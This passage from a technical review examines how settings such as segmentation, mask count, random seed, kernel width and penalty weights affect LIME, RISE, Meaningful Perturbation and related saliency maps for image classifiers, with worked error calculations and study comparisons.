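Segment Anything has a large lead in the deletion check but none in the preservation check. This may be because it tends to put a whole object into one segment, so hiding that segment removes the object entirely. When SLIC cuts a dog into six pieces, hiding the top three leaves half a dog, which is often enough for the network to identify it. Keeping only those three pieces is often enough too, so SLIC does well at preservation. Segment Anything's explanations were also somewhat larger, but size alone does not explain its lead, since SLIC's explanations were larger than Compact Watershed's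 and did worse in the deletion check.

A third test gave mixed results. It removed segments one by one until the prediction changed and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. Standard LIME did worse with Segment Anything (1.12) than with SLIC (0.81), but three modified versions did better, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50 with Segment Anything and about 0.8 with SLIC. The version of LIME made little difference in the other tests. In the deletion check, for example, all four versions scored between 72 and 74 with Segment Anything and between 39 and 40 with SLIC. Pihlgren and Främling similarly found that moving from a grid to SLIC raises SRG by more than most changes of formula do.

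Repeatability hardly differed between segmentation methods. Knab and colleagues ran each explanation 16 times, and the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with Segment Anything and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other methods. The consistency figures for documents ranged from 0.43 to 0.98. The two studies measure repeatability differently, but we would expect this contrast if the number of segments, which Knab and colleagues kept nearly constant, causes most of the variation between runs.

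Survey participants chose the explanation based on Segment Anything as the best in 1,042 of 1,740 cases. They were judging how well an explanation fitted their own understanding of the image and the predicted class, a criterion that is bound to favour an outline of the whole object. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not match how the model works. If a network recognises a guitar by its strings, a segment covering the whole guitar gets a high score, and the map looks convincing but doesn't show that the strings mattered. To address this, Knab and colleagues first compute a map from coarse segments, then split only the most important ones into the smaller segments nested inside them. The user decides how many segments to split and how often. The researchers also found that Segment Anything's advantage was smaller for a ResNet, whose input images are smaller,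 and they warn that it may not suit fields where identifying the meaningful features takes expert knowledge.

Medical imaging is such a field. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explained a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. They computed Kernel SHAP attributions for three kinds of unit: whole organs, cells of a regular three-dimensional lattice, and the same cells cut along organ boundaries. On eight test scans, the regular cells often scored best when the researchers removed units in order of attribution. The units that respected organ boundaries gave maps that were easier to interpret clinically and were particularly good at showing what had caused the network to mark tissue wrongly.

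Brioso and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability, but part of it may be due to the number of units. A scan had about nine organs and typically several hundred cells, and removal scores depend on how finely the image is cut even when every map is correct. In the earlier example, segment A adds 0.6 to the classifier's probability when visible, B adds 0.3, and C and D add nothing. The correct ranking of the four segments has an SRG of 0.42. If A and B are merged into one segment, the correct ranking has an SRG of 0.45, and if C and D are merged instead, it has an SRG of 0.30. A difference in SRG between two segmentations is therefore weak evidence about which gives the more faithful map, unless the segments are similar in number and size, or the curves at least count the pixels removed instead of the segments.

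## Mask sampling: number of samples, random seed and locality

An image with 50 segments has about $10^{15}$ possible masks, and LIME samples 1,000 of them by default. Drawing a new set from the same distribution changes every score in the map slightly, and this random error shrinks as the number of masks grows. Changing the distribution, for example by hiding a quarter of the image at a time instead of half, changes the values the scores converge to.

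### Random error in a LIME score

The default image version of LIME, which Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, keeps each of $d$ segments with probability 0.5. Its regression uses a ridge penalty, the sum of the squared weights, which pulls all the weights towards zero but does not limit how many are non-zero.

Suppose for simplicity that every mask counts equally and that there is no penalty. A segment's score is then close to a difference of two means: the average output over the masks that show the segment, minus the average over the masks that hide it. If the outputs in each group have a standard deviation of $s$, and each group contains half of the $N$ masks, the standard error of the score is

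$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N/2} + \frac{s^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the standard error is about 0.013. If two segments have true scores of 0.05 and 0.04, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.018, almost twice the true gap of 0.01. The weaker segment therefore gets the higher estimate in roughly 3 runs out of 10.

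| Masks | Standard error of one score | Runs that swap the two segments |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.018 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 13% |
| 8,700 | 0.004 | 5% |
| 16,000 | 0.003 | 1% |

The table assumes that the errors are roughly normal, that the two segments' errors are independent, and that the outputs vary equally whether a segment is visible or hidden. LIME's regression also accounts for the other segments, which removes some of the variation and should make the real errors smaller. The value of 0.2 is an example, which users can replace with the standard deviation of their recorded outputs.

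Finer segmentation makes the problem worse. If a user cuts every segment in two and each half gets half the score, the gaps between segments also halve, and telling them apart takes four times as many masks. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) used the text version of LIME, which masks words instead of segments, on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default of 5,000 samples, the explanations changed from run to run. The researchers reran LIME on hundreds of reports and concluded that repeatable results required at least about 50,000 samples. Using that many raised the time per report from seconds to minutes.

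### What happens when only the seed changes

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues tested the two simplest settings, random seed and number of masks, using LIME with 50 superpixels. They compared the map from one seed with the maps from four others, and a map from 500 masks with one from 1,000. The average SSIM across seeds was 0.59 for GoogLeNet, close to the 0.56 for ResNet-50 in the earlier table. SSIM was much lower for some photographs. In the photograph where the ordinary and robust ResNet-50 differed most in the seed test, the ordinary network's maps had an SSIM of 0.18. In the photograph where the two differed most in the sample-count test, the ordinary network's SSIM was 0.09.

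These figures probably exaggerate what a person would notice. An SSIM window that lies inside one superpixel compares just two numbers, because all its pixels share a score. If an irrelevant superpixel scores 0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next, the formula gives a value close to −1, although the superpixel hardly matters in either run. Most of a photograph may consist of such superpixels. This would also explain why LIME's average SRG in Pihlgren and Främling's comparison rose by less than two points between 400 masks and several thousand.

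*Inpainting Insights* measured only the strongest segments and found much better agreement. For each of 100 images, the researchers kept the segmentation fixed, ran LIME ten times and compared the rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest average scores. They used Kendall's $W$, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. LIME scored 0.889, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 between runs. The document study, which ranked all segments, found a correlation of only 0.43 for Quickshift segments. The images and networks also differ, but leaving out the weak segments should raise agreement by itself.

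Two versions of LIME that inpaint the hidden segments were less repeatable, with $W$ values of 0.852 and 0.723. In most of Agarwal and Nguyen's earlier comparisons, by contrast, inpainting made LIME less sensitive to its random masks.

### RISE and the number of masks

RISE divides its weighted sum of masks by $Np$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a cell and $Np$ is the number of masks in which a pixel should be visible on average. The actual number varies, and that adds an avoidable source of error. A pixel that happens to appear in 520 of 1,000 masks instead of 500 gets a score 4 per cent too high. For masks of ones and zeros, the standard error of a score $a$ is

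$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{s^2}{p} + \frac{a^2(1-p)}{p}\right)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$, $p = 0.5$ and 1,000 masks, the error is 0.018. Dividing by the actual number of appearances would remove the second term and halve the error to 0.009, with no extra queries. RISE's soft-edged masks reduce the second term somewhat.

Petsiuk and colleagues repeated their 2018 evaluation of RISE three times, and the insertion score for ResNet-50 was 0.7267 with a standard deviation of 0.0006. They made a similar comparison with the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point lies inside a box around the object, and took the small deviations as evidence that RISE is robust to the randomness of its masks. This holds for the dataset average, but scores for single images could vary much more. If the average covers all 50,000 validation images and their errors are independent, the standard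 deviation for a single image could be about 0.13. They also show maps with a noisy background, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks.

*GeoXplain* (2026) gives a more direct measurement, from RISE maps of weather-forecasting models. The average correlation between maps from independent sets of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. A simple model fits both numbers. If each map is a fixed signal plus noise whose variance falls as $1/N$, the correlation $r$ between two runs satisfies

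$$\frac{r}{1-r} \propto N.$$

The ratio is 2.1 at 1,024 masks. At 32 masks it should be 32 times smaller, which gives a correlation of 0.06, the same as the measured value. If the ratio keeps growing in proportion to the number of masks, 4,000 masks would give a correlation of about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 would take about 9,200. The study covered only nine variants of its test cases, and photographs may need more or fewer masks than weather data.

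Common settings are in this range. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks with an 8 × 8 grid. Petsiuk and colleagues used twice as many masks for ResNet-50, with slightly larger cells. The queries are independent, so users with enough hardware can run them in parallel (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

Another way to reduce noise is to change which masks enter the average. Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, adapted RISE to explain the distance between two items in a model's internal representation. They kept only the masks that changed the distance most. Masks that lowered the distance gave nearly the same pattern as masks that raised it, but with the sign reversed. Meijer and Bos therefore combined both groups to average out more noise, and they judged the maps by eye.

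### How much of the image to hide

The probability of keeping a cell changes what RISE measures because, as Covert and colleagues point out, how a user generates masks determines the distribution RISE averages over. For example, one idealised classifier might output 1 only if all four cells of an object are visible, while another might output 1 if any of them is.

| Probability of keeping a cell | All four needed: object | All four needed: background | Any one enough: object | Any one enough: background |
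|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.938 |
| 0.75 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 1 | 0.996 |

Keeping more of the image widens the gap between object and background from 0.012 to 0.106 for the classifier that needs all four cells, but shrinks it from 0.316 to 0.004 for the classifier that needs only one. Random error would easily hide the object at a gap of 0.004. RISE's default keep probability of 0.5 is a compromise that suits neither classifier especially well. A user who doesn't know which kind of evidence a network needs could make maps with two keep probabilities and compare them.

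### LIME's kernel width

LIME's kernel is supposed to keep the explanation local. In the default version, a mask's weight depends only on the share $t$ of segments that it hides:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default.

| Share hidden | Weight with ν = 0.25 | Weight with ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
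| 50% | 0.50 | 0.014 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.000004 |

LIME's default kernel does little to make it local, because the kernel can only reweight the masks that LIME has drawn, and nearly all of them hide about half of the image. With 50 segments, the chance that a mask hides five or fewer is about 2 in a billion.

Narrowing the kernel width to 0.1 lowers the weighted average share of hidden segments only from about half to 42 per cent, but it also makes the map noisier. By the usual formula for weighted samples, $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, 1,000 masks then contain as much information as about 350 equally weighted ones, compared with about 950 at the default width.

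The kernel width does not affect the limit for a linear classifier, but it does when segments work in combination. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, for example, detects a shape only when all its parts are visible. With a very wide kernel, each of four segments scores 0.125. With a very narrow one, only the untouched image and the masks that hide a single segment would count. Each score would then rise to 1 if LIME had drawn those masks, because hiding any part of the shape stops the detection, but in practice LIME almost never draws them.

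### A guarantee for LIME, and why it is so loose

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights settle down as the number of masks grows. For a network that outputs a probability, and without the ridge penalty, the weights lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their limit with probability at least $1-\eta$ if the number of masks $n$ satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{2^{21}\,d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

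The distance is measured over all the weights together. Doubling the number of segments multiplies the bound by slightly more than 128, and reducing the kernel width from 0.25 to 0.2 multiplies it by about $4 \times 10^{15}$.

This is an upper bound, so far fewer masks may be enough. With 50 segments, the default kernel, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the bound is about $10^{49}$ masks, although only $10^{15}$ different ones exist. The difference-of-means calculation, with outputs that vary by 0.2, suggests that about 1,100 masks would meet the same target.

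Much of the gap arises because the proof uses the smallest kernel weight that any mask can have. That weight belongs to the fully hidden image and is about 0.0003 with the default width, whereas a typical mask has a weight of 0.5. The proof then combines several such worst cases, which produces the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the theorem gives poor control when there are many segments or the kernel is narrow. The theorem establishes that LIME converges to a limit and that the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but users can't rely on it to choose how many masks to draw.

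### Stratified sampling

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's variants, lists instability as one of the method's four main problems and notes that greater stability often takes more computation. Several variants try to improve stability by choosing the masks better.

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) observes that some networks almost always fail when half of an image is missing. Their output is near zero for nearly every mask, which leaves the regression with almost no variation to fit. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised a hyena with a probability of 99.46 per cent. LIME's map still picked out a few segments when the image was divided into 50, but with 200 segments the network's outputs hardly varied and the segment scores were small and almost uniform.

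Their remedy is to draw a new keep probability for each mask, anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes every number of visible segments equally likely. To keep the same target as ordinary LIME, they multiply the weight of a mask with $i$ visible segments by

$$\frac{(d+1)\binom{d}{i}}{2^d}.$$

In a test on 150 ImageNet photographs with 50 to 200 segments and 1,000 masks, the outputs covered a wider range, the scores within each map differed more, and the surrogate model fitted better on average.

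However, the correction removes most of the benefit. With 50 segments, it multiplies the weight of a mask that hides 25 of them by 5.7, and the weight of a mask that hides five by about $10^{-7}$. The additional masks near the original image therefore have almost no effect on the regression. If we ignore LIME's own kernel, 1,000 stratified masks are about as informative as 250 ordinary masks when there are 50 segments, and 125 when there are 200. Random error should therefore be two to three times as large as with 1,000 ordinary masks.

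More random error could produce two of the reported improvements. It makes the scores within a map differ more, and a surrogate with 200 weights can closely fit 125 masks' worth of information even if the weights are meaningless. Rashid and colleagues ran each method ten times per image but do not report how well the runs agreed, which would have shown whether random error explains these improvements.

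Leaving out the correction would give the additional masks real influence, but it would also change what stratified LIME estimates, probably moving it towards Shapley values. Shapley values give the most weight to the masks that LIME rarely draws. Rashid and colleagues cite a 1972 formula that obtains Shapley values by averaging a segment's effect over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1.

### Sampling close to the image

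*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds locality into the sampling instead of the weights. Its first version, GLIME-Binomial, hides fewer segments in each mask and weights all masks equally. The paper proves that GLIME-Binomial has the same limit as LIME with the corresponding kernel.

They argue that LIME's kernel weights are so small that the ridge penalty dominates and pushes every score towards zero. This is true of the version they tested, which reached a Jaccard index of only about 0.4 for the top 20 segments, even with more than 2,000 masks. But they measured distance differently from the default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe. In the tested version, a mask that hides 10 of 20 segments has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, compared with 0.5 under the default. With the default weights and 1,000 masks, the penalty shrinks the scores by only about 1 per cent. The choice of distance function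 can therefore determine whether LIME works, yet few papers report it.

GLIME-Binomial keeps each segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width under this other distance. The table lists the resulting probabilities next to the Jaccard index between the top 20 segments from different seeds.

| σ | Share of segments hidden | Jaccard index, 128 masks | Jaccard index, 1,024 masks |
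|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect stability in the first row means little because, with 50 segments and 1,024 masks, the formula implies that more than 99 per cent of runs would hide nothing. Those runs would agree because the network would receive the same untouched image every time. At widths where the method hides a reasonable share of the image, repeated runs still disagree on a good part of the top 20.

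A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding segments, so it needs no replacement colour. Its Jaccard index stayed between 0.86 and 0.92 at every width and sample size in the comparison. But the gain in stability comes partly from a change in what the map measures, which is now the network's response to noise rather than to the removal of parts of the image.

### Stopping rules and repeated runs

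Fixing the random seed makes a LIME map reproducible, but every run then repeats the same random error. *Green LIME* (2025) attributes LIME's instability to choosing samples completely at random and proposes using statistical experimental design to choose them instead. Masks planned this way can give more precise estimates of the weights for the same number of queries, but the user still has to choose how much of the image to hide.

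According to Tan and colleagues, another variant, S-LIME, uses hypothesis tests during the run to find how many masks it needs for stable explanations, and this takes a lot of computation. Much of that computation is needed to rank segments with close scores. In the example of two segments that score 0.05 and 0.04, about 8,700 masks reduced the chance of a swap to 1 in 20. If the scores were 0.05 and 0.049, it would take 100 times as many, and if they were equal, no number would be enough. A user who only needs to know which segments matter could treat such near-ties as ties and stop much earlier.

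Stability indices, such as the consistency score in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measure how closely repeated runs agree, without changing the method. *Green LIME* objects that running LIME many times takes a lot of computation. A check that needs only one run is to split its masks into two halves, compute a map from each and correlate the two maps. By the same reasoning as for the weather maps, if the halves have a correlation of $r$, two full runs should have one of about $2r/(1+r)$. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between the halves suggests about 0.67 between full runs.

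A high value on any such index shows only that the user drew enough masks for the chosen distribution and segments. Consistent maps can still be unfaithful, as some maps for scanned pages were.

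## Sparsity and smoothness penalties in learned masks

Meaningful Perturbation learns a single mask, so its map has no error from mask sampling. The weights of the sparsity and smoothness penalties largely determine how much of the image the mask marks.

### The objective, term by term

Fong and Vedaldi look for the mask $m$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[f(\tilde{x}_{m,\tau})\bigr] + \lambda_1 \sum_u (1-m_u) + \lambda_2 \sum_u |\nabla m_u|^{\beta}.$$

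Here $m_u$ is 1 where cell $u$ of the mask leaves the image unchanged and 0 where it hides the image completely. Values in between partly blur the image.

The first term is the class score of the altered image, so the search hides whatever the network needs to recognize the class. This term averages the score over small random shifts $\tau$ of up to 3 pixels, because a mask that lowers the score only at one exact alignment probably depends on a quirk of the network.

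The second term, the sparsity penalty, is $\lambda_1$ times the number of hidden cells. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that without this penalty, hiding the whole image would be as good a solution as any other.

The third term, the smoothness penalty, raises the difference between each cell and its neighbours to the power $\beta$ (3 by default) and multiplies the total by $\lambda_2$. It discourages masks that lower the score by adding strange patterns to the image instead of hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 examples, the mask created swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used a flat colour instead of blur, it added sharp edges to the sky and failed to hide the pole. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that an area penalty alone still often produces scattered speckles.

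### The sparsity weight as a price

Suppose that the effects of hiding different regions add up, and ignore smoothness for now. Let $\lambda$ be the penalty for hiding the whole image. The best mask then hides a region when the drop in score exceeds $\lambda$ times the region's share of the image. For example, if three regions each cover a tenth of the image and hiding them lowers the score by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, the mask hides them when $\lambda$ is below 4, 2 and 0.5 respectively.

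| λ | Smallest drop worth hiding | Regions marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | three |
| 1 | 0.1 | two |
| 3 | 0.3 | one |

Above $\lambda = 4$, the mask is blank. The network and the image are the same in every row, and each mask is the correct solution for its weight. Fong and Vedaldi consider it a strength that their mask for a CD player left out the adjacent speakers, which other methods had highlighted. If the speakers contributed a little to the score, a mask learned with a lower weight might have included them.

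The same weight can also lead the mask to mark more regions in one image than in another. If the network's confidence is lower on a second image and all three drops are half as large, the mask marks one region instead of two at $\lambda = 1$.

Fong and Vedaldi used several weights. Their default is $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, but they used $10^{-5}$ for the cup example and $10^{-3}$ for the tests of object localisation. If the sum runs over the 784 cells of the 28 × 28 mask, the penalty for hiding the whole image is 0.078 at the default, 0.0078 in the cup example and 0.78 in the localisation tests. In the example with three regions, the default would mark all three and the localisation weight only two. A 56 × 56 mask has four times as many cells, so the same $\lambda_1$ penalises the same area four times as much, unless the software averages over cells instead of summing.

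### Why smoothness removes small and thin regions

The sparsity penalty grows with the area of a hidden region and the smoothness penalty with the length of its edge. For a square that is $s$ cells wide, where hiding each cell lowers the score by $g$, hiding the square completely pays when

$$g s^2 > \lambda_1 s^2 + 4\lambda_2 s, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{4\lambda_2}{g-\lambda_1}.$$

If $g$ is no larger than $\lambda_1$, no square is large enough to be included in the mask. With the default weights and $g = 0.0101$, the square must be more than 4 cells (32 image pixels) wide. A square of 3 × 3 cells lowers the score by 0.091 but adds a penalty of 0.121, so the mask leaves it out. A square of 5 × 5 cells lowers the score by 0.253 and adds a penalty of 0.203, so the mask includes it.

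Thin shapes have a lot of edge for their area, so by the same reasoning a strip must be more than $2\lambda_2/(g-\lambda_1)$ cells wide, here 2 cells or 16 pixels, to stay in the mask, however long it is. A smoothness weight that suits photographs of dogs could therefore remove a wire or a blood vessel from the mask.

These thresholds apply to masks that hide each cell fully or not at all. The default exponent of 3 favours partial hiding, because halving the height of an edge cuts its penalty to an eighth. If hiding a cell halfway has half the effect, the best uniform mask for the 3 × 3 square hides it by 50 per cent. With an exponent of 1, the best mask would not hide the square at all. The exponent can therefore determine whether weak evidence appears faintly or not at all.

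Fong and Vedaldi noticed that very small objects did not stand out in their maps and attributed this to the two penalties. The arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. If a square of 2 × 2 cells accounts for 0.9 of the score, hiding it adds only 0.08 in penalties, so the penalties should not remove it from the map. They are more likely to remove small objects whose class has a low score. Blurring the mask as it is enlarged may also contribute.

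### Deletion masks and preservation masks

The mask described so far hides as little as possible to lower the score, which Fong and Vedaldi call the deletion game. They also describe a preservation game, in which the mask keeps as little as possible while preserving the score. Both games pick out the same regions when the regions' effects add up, but they can disagree when regions duplicate or depend on each other.

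Suppose that the image contains two relevant regions of equal size and that the penalty is low enough for an explanation to pay.

| The network recognises the class if | Deletion mask hides | Preservation mask keeps | Combined objective marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| either region is visible | both | one | both |
| both regions are visible | one | both | both |

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) calls the combined objective the hybrid. This objective rewards a high score inside the marked area and a low score outside it. It avoids an arbitrary choice between the regions, but it gives the same map for both networks. Finding out whether the evidence is redundant requires the two separate masks.

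*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating sufficient and necessary explanations as separate optimisation problems. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls an explanation complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. For the two networks in the table, the smallest complete explanation again consists of both regions.

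When a learned mask keeps only one of two equivalent regions, the starting point of the search can decide which one it keeps. Let $a$ and $b$ be the visibility of the two regions, from 0 to 1, and let the score be $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, so either region is enough. If $c$ is the penalty for keeping one region, the preservation objective increases with $a$ at the rate $1-b-c$ and with $b$ at the rate $1-a-c$, so the more visible region gains visibility faster. With $c = 0.1$, a search that starts at $a = 0.51$ and $b = 0.49$ ends with the first region fully visible and the second hidden. Swapping the starting values reverses the result. Both masks are optimal, so a longer search or a better optimiser would not remove this ambiguity.

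Deletion has a different problem with this network. If the search starts from the untouched image, hiding a little of one region does not change the score, because the other is still fully visible. The gradient of the score is therefore zero, and since the sparsity penalty increases with any hiding, the mask stays blank. Starting with part of both regions already hidden avoids this problem, as Fong and Vedaldi's default start does. Their mask begins as a central circle just large enough to produce 99 per cent of the score drop from full blurring.

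*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows how redundancy affects preservation masks on real photographs. Its method, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that preserves a network's output. In scenes with a basket of strawberries, a row of monitors or a cluster of apples, its masks cover one or a few of the objects and leave out the rest. Trędowicz and colleagues rightly regard this as correct behaviour for a method that looks for sufficient evidence. But a reader who reads the map as a list of everything the network uses would wrongly conclude that the omitted objects had no influence.

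### Fixing the area instead of the weight

Fong and colleagues object to the 2017 objective on the ground that its terms are in different units. A class score, an area and a measure of raggedness have no natural exchange rate, so two masks made with different weights are hard to compare. Their alternative, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the share $a$ of the image that stays visible and finds the best mask of that size:

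$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\;\text{area}(m)=a} f(\tilde{x}_m).$$

To impose the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list of zeros and ones that has the right number of ones. The squared difference between the two lists enters the objective with an initial weight of 300, which doubles twice during the search. This weight is a hyperparameter too, but its value matters little once it is large enough to enforce the constraint.

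There is no smoothness penalty either, because the search is limited to the set $\mathcal{M}$ of smooth masks. Each active point on a coarse grid produces a disc that is fully visible in the middle and fades at the edge. Where discs overlap, the mask takes approximately the highest of their values. Ordinary averaging would also give a smooth mask, but few pixels would reach full visibility.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits the method with avoiding sensitivity to the sparsity weight. This is true of the weight itself, but the mask still depends on the chosen area. In the example of three regions, fixed areas of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same three masks as $\lambda = 3$, 1 and 0.3. The advantage of fixing the area is that 0.2 means a fifth of the image in every photograph, while the meaning of $\lambda = 1$ varies. If the network is less confident and all the drops are half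 as large, an area of 0.2 still marks two regions.

Someone still has to choose the area. If only a tenth of the image matters, half of a mask with an area of 0.2 must cover something irrelevant. If the network needs two regions at once and the area fits only one, every mask fails and the choice among them is arbitrary.

Fong and colleagues therefore compute masks for six areas from 5 to 80 per cent and pick the smallest that reaches a target score, which they set to the score of the untouched image. The area then depends on the image, but it also depends on the chosen target, which plays the role of $\lambda$ but is easier to interpret. In the additive example, if the full score is 0.65, a target of 100 per cent of that score requires all three regions, 90 per cent requires two and 60 per cent requires one.

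Their evaluation shows that no single set of mask areas suits every kind of picture. For the pointing game, which needs a map with a highest point, they added up four masks and smoothed the sum. The masks covered 2.5 to 20 per cent of the image on the PASCAL dataset and 1.8 to 10 per cent on COCO, where objects are smaller. According to the abstract, the method removes all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation. This is a fair description of the two penalty weights, but the areas, the target and the width of the discs remain.

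Computing masks for several areas is probably the most useful part of the method, because it shows the order in which evidence is added as the area grows, and the user does not have to defend the choice of a single area. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole image. On 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the chosen size. These results are from 2019, on networks such as VGG16, but a series of maps for different areas would be informative for a newer network too.

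### Blur radius, iterations and random starts

In the best-known study of sensitivity to hyperparameters, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured how three settings of Meaningful Perturbation affect its maps on ordinary and robust networks. They left the two penalty weights, which control the mask's size and smoothness, at their defaults, so the study doesn't show how those weights affect the maps.

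Raising the blur radius from 5 to 10 and then 30 made the ordinary ResNet-50's masks noisier and sparser, but made the robust network's masks smoother and more concentrated. The ResNet-50's masks may have become sparser because a stronger blur destroys more evidence per pixel, and since the score cannot fall below zero, a smaller mask is then enough. If so, the blur radius acts partly as a hidden sparsity setting.

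Bansal and colleagues varied the number of iterations, comparing masks after 10, 150 and 450 steps with those from the default of 300. Measured by SSIM, the robust networks' masks were 1.4 times as consistent as the ordinary networks'. For example, on a photograph of a studio couch, the search with the robust ResNet-50 settled within about 10 steps. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the loss kept fluctuating, and the mask was clean at step 209, noisy at 289, 309 and 319, clean again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The default of 300 falls within a noisy stretch. Bansal and colleagues chose this photograph because the two networks differed so much on it, so most searches are presumably steadier.

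They also replaced the circular start with random masks, because a central circle favours photographs with the object in the middle. The table gives the results for five random starts. Its last three columns give $s_{\text{image}}$, the average spread for a single image, for each quality score.

| Network | SSIM | Localisation error | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.74 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
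| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.96 | 0.073 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

On the photograph where the two ResNets differed most, the SSIM was 0.33 for the ordinary network and 0.99 for the robust one. Random starts therefore have a large effect on ordinary networks and hardly any on robust ones. Redundant evidence can fully explain this only if robust networks have much less of it. It seems more likely that ordinary networks respond to many fine patterns, each of which can lead the search to a different mask.

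Masks for newer networks still depend somewhat on the starting point. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five seeds on a small vision transformer and on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. Masks for the same network had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but after a cut-off of 0.5, two masks overlapped on only 52 to 62 per cent of their combined area. Masks for different networks overlapped by 12 or 13 per cent, so the choice of network mattered far more than the seed. These averages could still hide strong disagreement on pictures with several identical objects, where the seed might determine which one the mask keeps.

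In SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues found that lengthening the search from 50 to 500 steps made the masks sparser. It also lowered the class probability from 79.6 to 73.1 per cent when only the top 10 per cent of pixels were kept. They explain that a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels, so the test has to make up the 10 per cent with unranked ones. Stopping early can thus have much the same effect as a lower sparsity weight.

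### How people set the weights

Researchers can choose a classifier's settings by measuring its accuracy on new data. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that attribution methods have no comparable objective, and that several research groups have used the pointing game instead. The paper also mentions a method whose creators stress that it avoids hyperparameters, although their examples contain at least five hard-coded constants.

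*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) set the weight of its sparsity penalty by comparing the sizes of the loss terms and looking at maps for a few images. In a sweep around that value, performance was similar over a broad range, and higher weights gave smaller regions. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) instead chose a new weight for every image. For deletion masks, it tried up to 13 values, from highest to lowest, and stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed. This accounts for differences in confidence between images and replaces an abstract weight with a criterion readers can understand.

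SEAMS, by contrast, uses the same sparsity weight for every network and every kind of output that Trędowicz and colleagues explained. Its mask has a learnable budget $\alpha$, roughly the share of the image it may keep, and the search minimises the squared change in the network's output plus $2\alpha$. The resulting budgets differed. On ten images, the small transformer's masks kept an average of 1.7 per cent of the image when the aim was to preserve the class probability, and 8.6 per cent when it was to preserve the network's 384-number summary of the whole image. Preserving 384 numbers may well take more pixels than preserving one. However, squared changes in a probability and in a list of numbers are also in different units, so the weight of 2 does not represent the same trade-off in both cases. Fong and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and fixing the weight does not answer it.

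Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, explain video classifiers with two masks, one for pixels and one for frames. They set the four penalty weights with an automated search on held-out clips. Their main change is to apply the area penalty only when a mask exceeds its target area. A penalty like the one in Extremal Perturbations also applies when the mask is below the target, so it pushes the mask to fill the target area even when a smaller mask would be enough.

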